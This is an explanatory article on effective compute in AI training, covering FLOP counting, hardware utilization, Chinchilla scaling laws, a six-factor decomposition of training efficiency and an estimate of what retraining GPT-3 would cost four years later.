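# How effective compute in AI training divides into hardware, compute and efficiency

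## Effective compute, its six factors and the two ways to group them

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run by combining how much arithmetic the computers did with how efficiently the developer turned that arithmetic into results. If one developer does twice as much arithmetic as another, and its methods need half as much to reach the same result, its effective compute is four times as large. Forecasters use the measure to estimate how much of the improvement in new models comes from developers spending more money and how much comes from using that money more efficiently.

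### What goes into a training run

A training run needs a model, data, chips and time. A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a passage of text into probabilities for what comes next. The data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips run batches of text through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Training the largest models usually takes two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

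The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount, like litres, and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres per second. "FLOPs" is often used loosely in the literature for both.

For a language model the total is easy to estimate. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When one token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2N FLOP. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice that. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, and the whole run takes

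C ≈ 6ND.

The rule of 6N per token appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out some computation, mainly the part of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones) that grows with the length of the passage. The omission rarely matters much. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fully counted the computation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's figures. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, so for them N counts only the active parameters.

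On the hardware side, manufacturers publish a peak rate for each chip. The peak depends on the number format, or how many bits the chip uses for each number, which complicates comparisons between runs such as those of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion FLOP per second (312 TFLOP/s) for Nvidia's A100 and about 989 TFLOP/s for its successor, the H100.

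Training runs fall well short of the chips' peak rate. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. The usual measure of the share of peak that a run achieves is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives it as the tokens processed per second, times the FLOP the model needs per token, divided by the peak rate. For a whole cluster, the divisor is the combined peak of all the chips, as in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026). Suppose 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model at a million tokens per second. The model needs 6 × 70 billion FLOP per token, so the useful rate is 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the MFU is 42%.

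Only the arithmetic that the model itself requires counts towards MFU. When memory is short, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. This keeps the chips busier but does not advance the training run, so MFU does not rise.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to filling in its database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large runs at 30–50%. Erben and colleagues give a wider range, 20–60%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a steady 21% on Nvidia's B300 chips, near the bottom of that range. Its average over all executed steps was 18%, because the system was slow to get going again after restarts. A run with low utilization can still be fast. These B300s have a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip, while an H100 at 40% delivers about 396.

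There are two ways to estimate the compute of a training run. The first counts operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six. The second multiplies the number of chips, training time, peak rate and utilization. In its guide, Epoch AI applies the second method to ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 days of V100 chip time to train. At 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilization. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some of the inputs are guesses.

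### Loss, and the balance of model and data

Compute is an input to training, and the standard measure of the result is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The exponential of the loss, called the perplexity, is easier to picture. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

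A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L₀ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not fully predictable. (The original paper uses E for this term, but E stands for something else below.) The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Both shrink slowly as N and D grow.

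The constants have a history. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of N and D in three ways, and the fit of this formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's figures and refitted the curve. They traced the trouble to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to constants that the paper had rounded too far. Their version is

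L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

What it implies is clearest in the pair of models that made the law famous. Gopher was a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021. Chinchilla was the test case that Hoffmann and colleagues built on about the same compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Putting both into the refitted formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
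|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, and its additional data lowers it by more. The net difference in loss looks tiny, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate size and data, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

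The best balance for a given budget follows from the formula. With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the gain from the extra size exactly offsets the harm from the missing tokens, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Combining this with C = 6ND gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best number of tokens that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore have about 3.2 times the parameters and train on about 3.2 times the tokens. The 2020 scaling laws gave 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, which led to models like Gopher. Because α and β are so close, the best ratio of tokens to parameters, around 20, also barely changes with scale, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal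 Scaling* (2025) shows. With the refitted constants, it would fall by about a sixth over a thousandfold increase in compute. For Chinchilla's budget, the refitted formula gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what the team chose.

To reach Gopher's predicted loss of 2.000, a well-balanced run would need about 47 billion parameters, 890 billion tokens and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the compute Gopher used. A compute multiplier is the compute an old method needs divided by the compute a new one needs for the same result, so here it is 2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) similarly compares the 2020 scaling laws with Chinchilla's and reports a multiplier of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM. The multiplier increases with scale, so a single number can't describe the gain at every scale.

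*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the balance of 20 to 1 is best only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer that expects to serve millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more tokens because it costs less per use, even though that choice looks wasteful when judged by training compute alone.

### Where effective compute comes from

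Effective compute is defined relative to a baseline, which is a model together with the methods and data behind it. The effective compute of a new run is the compute that the baseline methods would have needed to match the new run's performance. It equals the compute the new run actually used times its compute multiplier over the baseline. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI uses the same definition, efficiency gain times training compute.

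The idea goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The two OpenAI researchers measured how much arithmetic it took to match AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, on a standard test of image recognition. By 2019 it took 44 times less, because training needed 22 times fewer passes over the images and each pass took about half as much arithmetic. They then multiplied the growth in compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, a factor of 300,000, by the efficiency gain up to 2018, a factor of 25, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective training compute". They pictured this as scaling up the 2012 methods, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, until they matched the models of 2018. Hernandez and Brown reasonably called this part of their paper more speculative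 than the rest, since it applies a gain from image recognition to game-playing and language systems.

Their paper also shows how much a multiplier depends on what it holds fixed. In translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years, much faster than in images. The 44-fold gain in images assumes AlexNet's full training schedule of 90 passes over the data. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. An effective-compute figure therefore means little without a stated baseline and performance level.

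### The six factors

Hernandez and Brown divided effective compute into two factors, and a later scheme divides it into six. The six-factor scheme comes from an estimate of what it would take to retrain GPT-3 four years later, and it is useful because it separates factors that different people control.

The first is cluster size, n, the number of chips working together. The second is chip performance, p, the peak FLOP/s of one chip at a stated number format. The third is training duration, t, in wall-clock time. Their product is the hardware that goes into the run:

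H = n · p · t.

With p in FLOP/s and t in seconds, H is the number of operations the cluster could have done if every chip had run at peak performance. H is easier to quote in equivalent GPU-hours, which are hours of chip time weighted by peak performance. If an hour on an H100 counts as 1, an hour on an A100 counts as 312/989, or about 0.32. This weighting is crude because it ignores the speed of a chip's memory and of the network between chips, whose effects are included in the next factor.

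That factor is hardware efficiency, u, the useful training FLOP divided by the FLOP that the chips could have done at the reference peak rate. MFU is the usual measure of it. For the arithmetic to come out exactly, u has to be the average over the whole of t, stoppages included. This is a less flattering number than the MFU of a good afternoon. Hardware times hardware efficiency is the compute:

C = H · u.

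The last two factors are multipliers against the baseline. Algorithmic efficiency, a, is the factor by which better architectures and training methods cut the compute needed for a given performance, and data quality, d, is the factor by which better training data does. If a is 3, the new methods get by on a third of the compute. Then effective compute is

E = C · (a · d) = H · (u · a · d).

Both expressions multiply the same six numbers but group them differently. The first groups u with the machine factors, inside C, while the second groups it with the know-how factors.

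Some gains could be counted under either a or d. The move to Chinchilla's balance fits better under a, since the developer changed the size of the model without improving the text, though it could also be called a gain from data because it meant more text per parameter. Epoch AI's essay argues that much of what the literature calls algorithmic progress may be better data. Where that is so, the two factors are hard to estimate separately, but their product is not affected.

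### Two kinds of requirement

The same bracketing gives two answers to the question of what a certain level of performance costs. Fix the level, and let E* be the compute that the baseline methods would need to reach it. A developer with algorithmic efficiency a and data quality d reaches it when C · a · d = E*. So the compute requirement is

C_req = E* / (a · d).

The developer reaches the same level when H · u · a · d = E*, so the hardware requirement is

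H_req = E* / (u · a · d) = C_req / u.

The hardware requirement equals the compute requirement divided by utilization, u. At 40% utilization, a run that needs 10²⁴ useful FLOP needs chips that could do 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time at full utilization. If better methods and data cut the compute requirement sixfold while utilization rises by a third, the hardware requirement falls eightfold.

From here it is easy to see why neither grouping is the right one. Dividing what a developer has by what it needs gives

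E / E* = C / C_req = H / H_req.

A developer with ten times the compute it needs for some level of performance also has ten times the hardware it needs. Moving u from one side to the other changes the resources and the requirements together, and the ratio stays put. (It is a bit like working out whether a car can make a journey. One can compare the fuel in the tank with the fuel the trip requires, or the energy that reaches the wheels with the energy the trip requires there. The engine's losses are in one comparison and not the other, and the car gets just as far.)

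In the six-factor scheme, "resources" means either hardware or compute, depending on the grouping, and "efficiency" means the inverse of the matching requirement. Efficiency therefore includes u in only one of the groupings, so two writers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how fast efficiency is improving.

### A worked comparison

Suppose developer A trains a model on 25,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% MFU, and developer B trains one on 10,000 A100s for 30 days at 30%. Suppose also that A's algorithms are three times as efficient as B's and its data twice as good. Those last two numbers are assumptions, and in real cases they are by far the hardest to find out.

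| Factor | A | B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size (n) | 25,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Chip performance (p) | 989 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 3.17 |
| Training duration (t) | 100 days | 30 days | 3.33 |
| Hardware (H) | 60 million H100-hours | 2.27 million H100-hours | 26.4 |
| Hardware efficiency (u) | 40% | 30% | 1.33 |
| Compute (C) | 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 35.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (a) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
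| Data quality (d) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Effective compute (E), with B's methods as baseline | 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 211 |

None of the gaps in the first three rows is dramatic, but multiplied together they make a 26-fold difference in hardware. Better utilization raises that to a 35-fold difference in compute. The assumed gains in algorithms and data bring the total difference in effective compute to 211-fold. This total can be grouped as compute times the gains in algorithms and data (35.2 × 6), or as hardware times the gains in utilization, algorithms and data (26.4 × 8).

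To match B's model with its own methods, A would need a sixth of B's compute, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. It would need an eighth of the hardware time B used, or about 284,000 H100-hours. A's cluster could provide that in a little over eleven hours, while B's training took thirty days.

### What each grouping is for

Counting in hardware makes sense when chips or money are the constraint. A developer pays for chips by the hour, and an hour they spend idle, waiting for data, costs as much as an hour of useful work. A government that wants to know what a rival could train with a given stock of chips also has to start from H, then estimate how well the rival can use them. Better utilization saves chips or money in these cases, so it belongs with the other improvements in efficiency.

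The cost of training can fall much more than the amount of arithmetic it requires. Hernandez and Brown found that the arithmetic needed to match ResNet-50, another image-recognition network, had fallen tenfold in four years. They also cite DAWNBench, a public contest in which the cost of training to the same accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in under a year. That drop reflects better algorithms, faster chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware. The factor of 184 is therefore useful for budgeting, while the factor of ten is a better measure of progress in the science of training.

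Compute is the better unit for comparing models. C measures the computation used to train a model, regardless of whose chips did it or how long they sat idle. It fits scaling laws, which take N and D as inputs, and outsiders can often work it out from published parameter and token counts without knowing about the cluster. Legal thresholds also use it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example, A is well above that threshold and B is below it. Two developers could also run identical clusters for the same length of time and end up on opposite sides of the threshold if one got 25% utilization and the other 50%.

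Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators measure compute with a "hardware-based" method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak rate, the duration of training and utilization. The name can be misleading, because the method still yields C. The threshold is set in useful FLOP, and the chips are used only to calculate how many were performed.

### Why the amount of data is not a seventh factor

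The list includes data quality but not data quantity, even though half of the Chinchilla result is about quantity. Quantity is left out because compute already accounts for it. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer that has fixed its compute C and model size N has also fixed the number of training tokens D, at about C/(6N). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this as a direct trade-off between parameters and tokens.

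At 20 tokens per parameter, B's compute in the example could train a model of about 140 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens, and A's could train one of about 840 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. A therefore uses about six times as many parameters and six times as much text, which together account for the 35-fold increase in compute. Adding the extra text as a separate factor would count it twice.

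At a given level of compute, developers can split the budget between N and D well or badly, and the scheme counts a bad split as lower algorithmic efficiency. On that reading, Gopher's algorithmic efficiency, a, was half that of a well-balanced run. The scheme would also give a lower a to a developer that deliberately overtrains a small model to save on running costs, even though that choice isn't a mistake.

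The argument assumes that enough fresh text is available. The Chinchilla fits come from models that saw less than one full pass over their data, and Hoffmann and colleagues left repeated passes to future work. A developer that runs out of good text and has to repeat it or add worse text will get less from the same 6ND. The scheme can represent this loss only as a fall in d. A shortage of data can therefore appear as lower data quality, so a fixed value of d is safest for runs that are not close to exhausting the supply of good text. Quantity and quality are also linked in a smaller way. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better data.

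### Shares are accounting

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so one can calculate each factor's share of a gain. In the comparison of A and B, hardware accounts for 61% of the 211-fold difference on a logarithmic scale, hardware efficiency for 5%, algorithms for 21% and data for 13%. Resources therefore explain 61% of the gap when the factors are grouped by hardware and 67% when they are grouped by compute. The choice of grouping makes little difference here because u is a small factor, but it matters more where utilization has doubled or tripled.

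Either way, the percentages show how a total divides up, not what would have happened if one factor had stayed the same. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so a developer with only B's hardware might never have reached A's threefold advantage in algorithms. Conversely, a 25,000-chip cluster is worth building only if somebody knows how to keep that many chips busy and has a training method that still improves at that scale. The factors are also not strictly independent when multiplied together. Hernandez and Brown suspected that gains from separate innovations combine in unpredictable ways, and later experiments at MIT, which reran old and new algorithms, found that some gains grow with the amount of compute used. If A's factor of 3 is such a gain, it might have been 2 at B's scale, and part of the share assigned to algorithms in the table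 would then be due to A's greater compute.

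## What it would take to train GPT-3 again four years later

Around early 2024, the forecaster who set out the six-factor scheme estimated that OpenAI, using everything it had learned in the four years since GPT-3, would need about 414 times less hardware and 170 times less compute to train an equally good model. The forecaster concluded that efficiency had contributed about as much to recent progress as resources had, contrary to the common view that developers were simply training bigger models on more data. Nobody had trained such a model, and both totals come from multiplying estimates of separate gains, some much better supported by evidence than others.

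### The original run

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, describe GPT-3's run using measurements that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI used 10,000 Nvidia V100s, chips two generations older than the H100, for 14.8 days. Each V100 has a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and delivered about 24.6, a little under 20%. In the notation of the six factors,

H = 10,000 × 125 × 10¹² × 14.8 × 86,400 ≈ 1.60 × 10²⁴ FLOP

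C = H × 19.6% ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

This agrees with the earlier count from parameters and tokens. In equivalent GPU-hours, the run took 3.55 million V100-hours, or about 449,000 H100-hours.

An H100 cluster with the same combined peak would need only 1,264 chips. If the estimate is right, that cluster could train a model equal to GPT-3 in about 51 minutes. The run would take about 1,080 H100-hours, which would cost about $3,700 at the 2024 cloud price of $3.44 an hour given in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of efficiency gains in small language models. It would use about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a model with roughly 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

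"As good as GPT-3" means a base model (one with no post-training) that scores similarly to GPT-3 across a broad set of standard tests. Users should also prefer it to GPT-3 about half the time. The forecaster admitted that this definition is not rigorous.

### Multiplying the gains

The forecaster, who was not a machine-learning practitioner, chose a handful of well-known improvements with large reported effects and gave each a probability distribution. A computer then drew one value from each distribution, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The estimate is the median of the products.

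| Gain | Median | Range | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved transformer ("Transformer++") | 2.5 | 1.25–6 | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5 | 1.25–5 | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Unpublished methods | 3.5 | 1.5–13 | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.0 | 1.5–4.5 | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Better data | 2.2 | 1–6 | Data quality |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 1.7–3.3 | Hardware efficiency |

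The forecaster was 80% confident that each gain fell within its range, except for mixtures of experts, where the figure was 90%.

The gains can overlap. A change to one part of a network may help less once the developer has improved another part, and mixtures of experts need more memory, which can lower utilization. The forecaster therefore put the gains in a fixed order and tried to estimate each one given those before it.

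One rule excluded help from any model as good as GPT-3 or better. A developer with GPT-4 could use it to write or select training text for a smaller model, which would make the retraining far cheaper. But the exercise was meant to study progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to use.

### The evidence for each gain

The improved transformer combines several small changes that most developers adopted after GPT-3, including a different way of encoding each token's position, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside the network in range, and a modified optimizer. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, in their paper introducing the Mamba architecture, found that these changes together reached the same loss as the original design with about a sixth of the compute. But their largest models had only 1.3 billion parameters and used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and gains often shrink in bigger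 models. Llama-65B and Chinchilla also performed about equally well with almost the same compute and recipe, even though they encoded position differently. The forecaster therefore cut the sixfold gain to 2.5, though no direct measurement at GPT-3's scale supports that figure.

Published gains from mixtures of experts ranged from four to seven times. Google's Switch Transformer is at the top of that range. It had 1.5 trillion parameters but used only 0.1% of them for each token, and Patterson and colleagues cite a pre-training speed-up of up to seven times on the same computing resources. However, researchers at Meta had found that the benefit declined with scale, though their design had 512 experts where others used 8 or 16. A median of 2.5 seems fair given this evidence.

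The largest median, 3.5, is for methods that OpenAI had supposedly developed and kept secret, and the evidence for them is thin. Open models had mostly failed to match GPT-3.5 during 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra had reportedly used four to five times GPT-4's compute without doing better on language tasks. OpenAI had also cut its price by a factor of 2.5 between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and had hired many researchers from Google. But the price cut is better evidence about the cost of running a model than the cost of training one, and the lead over open models could have come from mixtures of experts, better data or better post-training. The Gemini comparison is doubtful too. By the forecaster's figures, Gemini Ultra used 85 times GPT-3's hardware and 287 times its compute, which implies a utilization of about 66%. Google had reported 46% for PaLM, an earlier large model. At that rate, Gemini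 Ultra would have used about three times GPT-4's compute, leaving a smaller gap for secret methods to explain.

The gain from Chinchilla's balance, which looked like the safest of the six, is smaller once the scaling law's constants are corrected. An analysis by the training company MosaicML estimated that a model with 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens should slightly outperform GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. That estimate fits the law's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.009, and a balanced run needs 41 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens and 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to match it. The gain is then about 1.65-fold, near the bottom of the forecaster's range. That correction alone would lower the total saving in hardware from 414-fold to about 230-fold.

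For data, the forecaster relied on two results from small models. Microsoft's phi-1.5-web-only was trained on web pages that a classifier had picked for their educational value, and it outperformed Falcon 1.3B with about 3.5 times fewer training tokens. GPT-4 had labelled 100,000 examples to train the classifier, but people could have labelled them for about €25,000, so this didn't break the rule against using stronger models. The Falcon team had shown that strict filtering and removing duplicates gave roughly a threefold gain over the Pile, a widely used public dataset. The models were much smaller than GPT-3 and differed in design as well as data, so a median of 2.2 with a range starting at 1 (no gain) was suitably cautious. Later experiments tried to separate the effects of data and method more carefully.

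Hardware efficiency is much easier to check. A 2.5-fold gain over GPT-3's 19.6% utilization gives 49%, with a range of 33% to 65%. PaLM had already reached 46%, and MosaicML had reached 40% with a 30-billion-parameter model on 512 H100s. Dao reported 72% for small models, using a faster way of calculating attention. Training with 8-bit numbers can also raise the figure, since the reference peak is for 16 bits. One cloud company had reported a 60% gain from 8-bit training.

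Most later runs achieved less than 49% utilization. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives 38–43% for Llama 3.1 and 39% for Llama 4, about twice GPT-3's rate. OpenAI spent perhaps $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019 to train a smaller model, the largest GPT-2, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it in 2024 for $672. After allowing for cheaper chips and less arithmetic, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes a factor of roughly 2.25 to better use of the hardware. This independent estimate is close to the forecaster's, but the 2019 figures are so uncertain that the true factor could be negligible or much larger.

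### Checking the totals

The medians in the table multiply to 361, but the forecaster reports 414. If hardware efficiency is left out, they multiply to 144, but the forecaster reports 170.

Part of the reason is that the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. The forecaster also raised every draw below 1 to 1, since a developer would not adopt a change that made training worse. This raises the products without changing the six medians.

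The listed medians also don't quite fit their ranges. Four of the six distributions are lognormal, meaning symmetric on a multiplicative scale, so the median should be the square root of the product of the low and high ends. For unpublished methods that is √(1.5 × 13), or 4.4, rather than the listed 3.5. The improved transformer should have a median of 2.7 and data 2.4. These medians give a product of about 555, so the reported 414 lies between the results of the two ways of reading the table.

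None of this matters much compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The forecaster estimated a 27% chance of a saving of more than 1,000-fold. If the results are roughly lognormal, that implies an 80% range from about 65-fold to 2,600-fold.

The forecaster also misstates the yearly rate for hardware as 4.3 times, which would give only a 342-fold gain over four years. A 414-fold gain works out at 4.5 times a year. The rate for compute, 3.6 times a year, is correct.

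Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model gave slower progress under its standard settings at the time. Those settings had algorithmic efficiency growing 2.3 times a year and hardware efficiency 1.35 times, with no separate allowance for data. Over four years, these rates reduce the compute needed by a factor of 28 and the hardware needed by a factor of 93. The forecaster thought these estimates were somewhat low but well within the range of error.

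### Resources from GPT-3 to GPT-4

To compare efficiency with resources, the forecaster used the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4's training, so these figures rely on industry reports.

| Factor | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | 10,000 V100s | 25,000 A100s | 2.5 |
| Chip performance | 125 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Training duration | 14.8 days | about 95 days | 6.4 |
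| Hardware | 0.45 million H100-hours | 18 million H100-hours | 40 |
| Hardware efficiency | 19.6% | about 34% | 1.7 |
| Compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 68 |

Hardware grew 40-fold, and compute grew 68-fold because utilization also rose. The biggest factor was that OpenAI ran the cluster for about three months instead of two weeks, which accounts for half of the growth in hardware on a logarithmic scale. A developer can't easily repeat that, because another sixfold increase would mean training for more than a year and a half.

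The comparison between 40 and 414 is lopsided, and it makes efficiency look far more important than resources. GPT-4 was a real model that OpenAI finished training in August 2022, whereas the retraining run is hypothetical, uses the methods of early 2024 and assumes that every gain works as hoped. To address this, the forecaster added a hypothetical run on the resource side, consisting of 50,000 H100s running for 100 days at 50% utilization. That run would have 267 times GPT-3's hardware and 668 times its compute.

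| Comparison | Growth in resources | Gain in efficiency | Efficiency's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in hardware | 40 | 414 | 62% |
| GPT-4, in compute | 68 | 170 | 55% |
| Hypothetical 2024 run, in hardware | 267 | 414 | 52% |
| Hypothetical 2024 run, in compute | 668 | 170 | 44% |

The last two rows are the fairer comparisons, and they support "about equally". We can also match the dates by measuring efficiency only up to when OpenAI trained GPT-4, about two and a half years after GPT-3. At 4.5 times a year, efficiency would have improved about 43-fold by then, compared with the 40-fold growth in hardware. This assumes that progress was steady and that OpenAI used each gain as soon as it was available.

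It's fairly safe to say that neither side dwarfed the other, even if the estimate is far off, mostly because logarithmic shares change slowly. With the smaller Chinchilla gain and no unpublished methods, the saving in hardware falls from 414-fold to 65-fold, but efficiency's share, measured against the hypothetical 2024 run, drops only from 52% to 43%. The 414-fold figure is much less reliable than the conclusion about shares.

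Starting from GPT-3 also makes the saving look larger, because GPT-3 had too little data for its size, was not a mixture of experts, and used its chips at only a fifth of their peak rate. A developer can fix the balance of model and data only once, and utilization cannot pass 100% of the peak for a given number format. The Chinchilla and hardware gains together account for a factor of 7.5 in the 414-fold saving. Without them the saving is 55-fold, or a factor of 2.7 a year, which is a better guide to what might continue. The forecaster recognized these limits but still expected efficiency to improve faster in future, mainly because AI models could help to select training data, write it and eventually do algorithmic research.

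### The choice of yardstick

Every figure so far depends on what counts as matching GPT-3. If a developer adds a large amount of synthetic code to the training data, the compute needed to score 50% on HumanEval, a programming test, might fall a lot, while the compute needed to score 50% on MMLU's exam questions might hardly change. Averaging many tests helps only partly, because someone still has to choose the pass mark, and the gain at an average score of 50% may differ from the gain at 90%.

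The measured gain can differ greatly between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs. Smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, needed several times less pre-training compute for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and orders of magnitude less on the mathematics test MATH. The 7-billion-parameter version kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. A measurement on mathematics alone would have greatly overestimated the gain.

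Another example is Gopher, which looks wasteful when judged by its loss. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, it needed less than a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed for the same score, according to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. One of them, Cerebras-GPT, followed Chinchilla's balance.

Some improvements can't be expressed as a multiplier. GPT-3 handles only text, and no amount of additional compute would have taught it to interpret images. On a test with images, the efficiency gain since 2020 would therefore be infinite, which the forecaster rightly called silly. Steven Byrnes similarly argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that changes such as adding images, or training a model on human feedback, don't really translate into a quantity of compute saved. Because of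 these problems, the forecaster advised against making effective compute central to regulation for now, but still found the measure useful for forecasting.

### Nesov's objection

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of language models, thought the estimate greatly overstated algorithmic progress. He argued that nobody was solving the right optimization problem before Chinchilla. In his view, a proper comparison starts with a target perplexity and an enormous fixed dataset. For each architecture, the researcher adjusts the model's size and shape, how much of it is active for each token, and the number of training tokens to reach the target with as little compute as possible. Repeating this for several targets gives a curve for each architecture, and the gap between two curves at the same perplexity is the true gain in training efficiency.

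By this standard, Nesov saw a gain of about six times since GPT-3 from Gu and Dao's results, plus an unknown amount from mixtures of experts and perhaps more from lower-precision arithmetic. He doubted there was much else. He thought much of what people called algorithmic progress was a growing willingness and ability to run larger experiments. Researchers had once used small datasets and stopped training when improvement seemed to stall, but later they prepared more data and kept training.

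The forecaster agreed that this would measure algorithms more systematically, but pointed out that it would miss differences in data quality. Nesov accepted that data was a separate matter. Models with only 50 million parameters can match good human players at chess or Go when they learn from the right games, so better data could in principle help a great deal. But he thought nobody yet knew how to produce better data for language models at scale.

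The two gave similar numbers. The forecaster's medians for the improved transformer and mixtures of experts multiply to 6.25, and Nesov's figure for the transformer changes alone was about 6. They disagreed about whether to count Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. Nesov would exclude it, since a fair test would give the old architecture the best balance too. Effective compute includes it because the baseline is GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it. The forecaster's baseline is the right one for explaining why models improved after 2020, but Nesov's is better for predicting the future because it leaves out the gain from correcting an old mistake.

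His expectation that little remained to be found now looks too strong. Muon alone, an optimizer from 2024, roughly halves the compute needed, according to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. But in later experiments at MIT, most of the gain from algorithms came from very few changes, which fits his broader view.

### A real model with GPT-3's compute

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the older approach would have needed to reach the new model's score, using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among GPT models without reasoning training. The estimate implies that efficiency improved by a factor of about two to five a year, or roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over the five years between the models. The forecaster's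 3.6 times a year would give about 600-fold, which falls within this very wide range.

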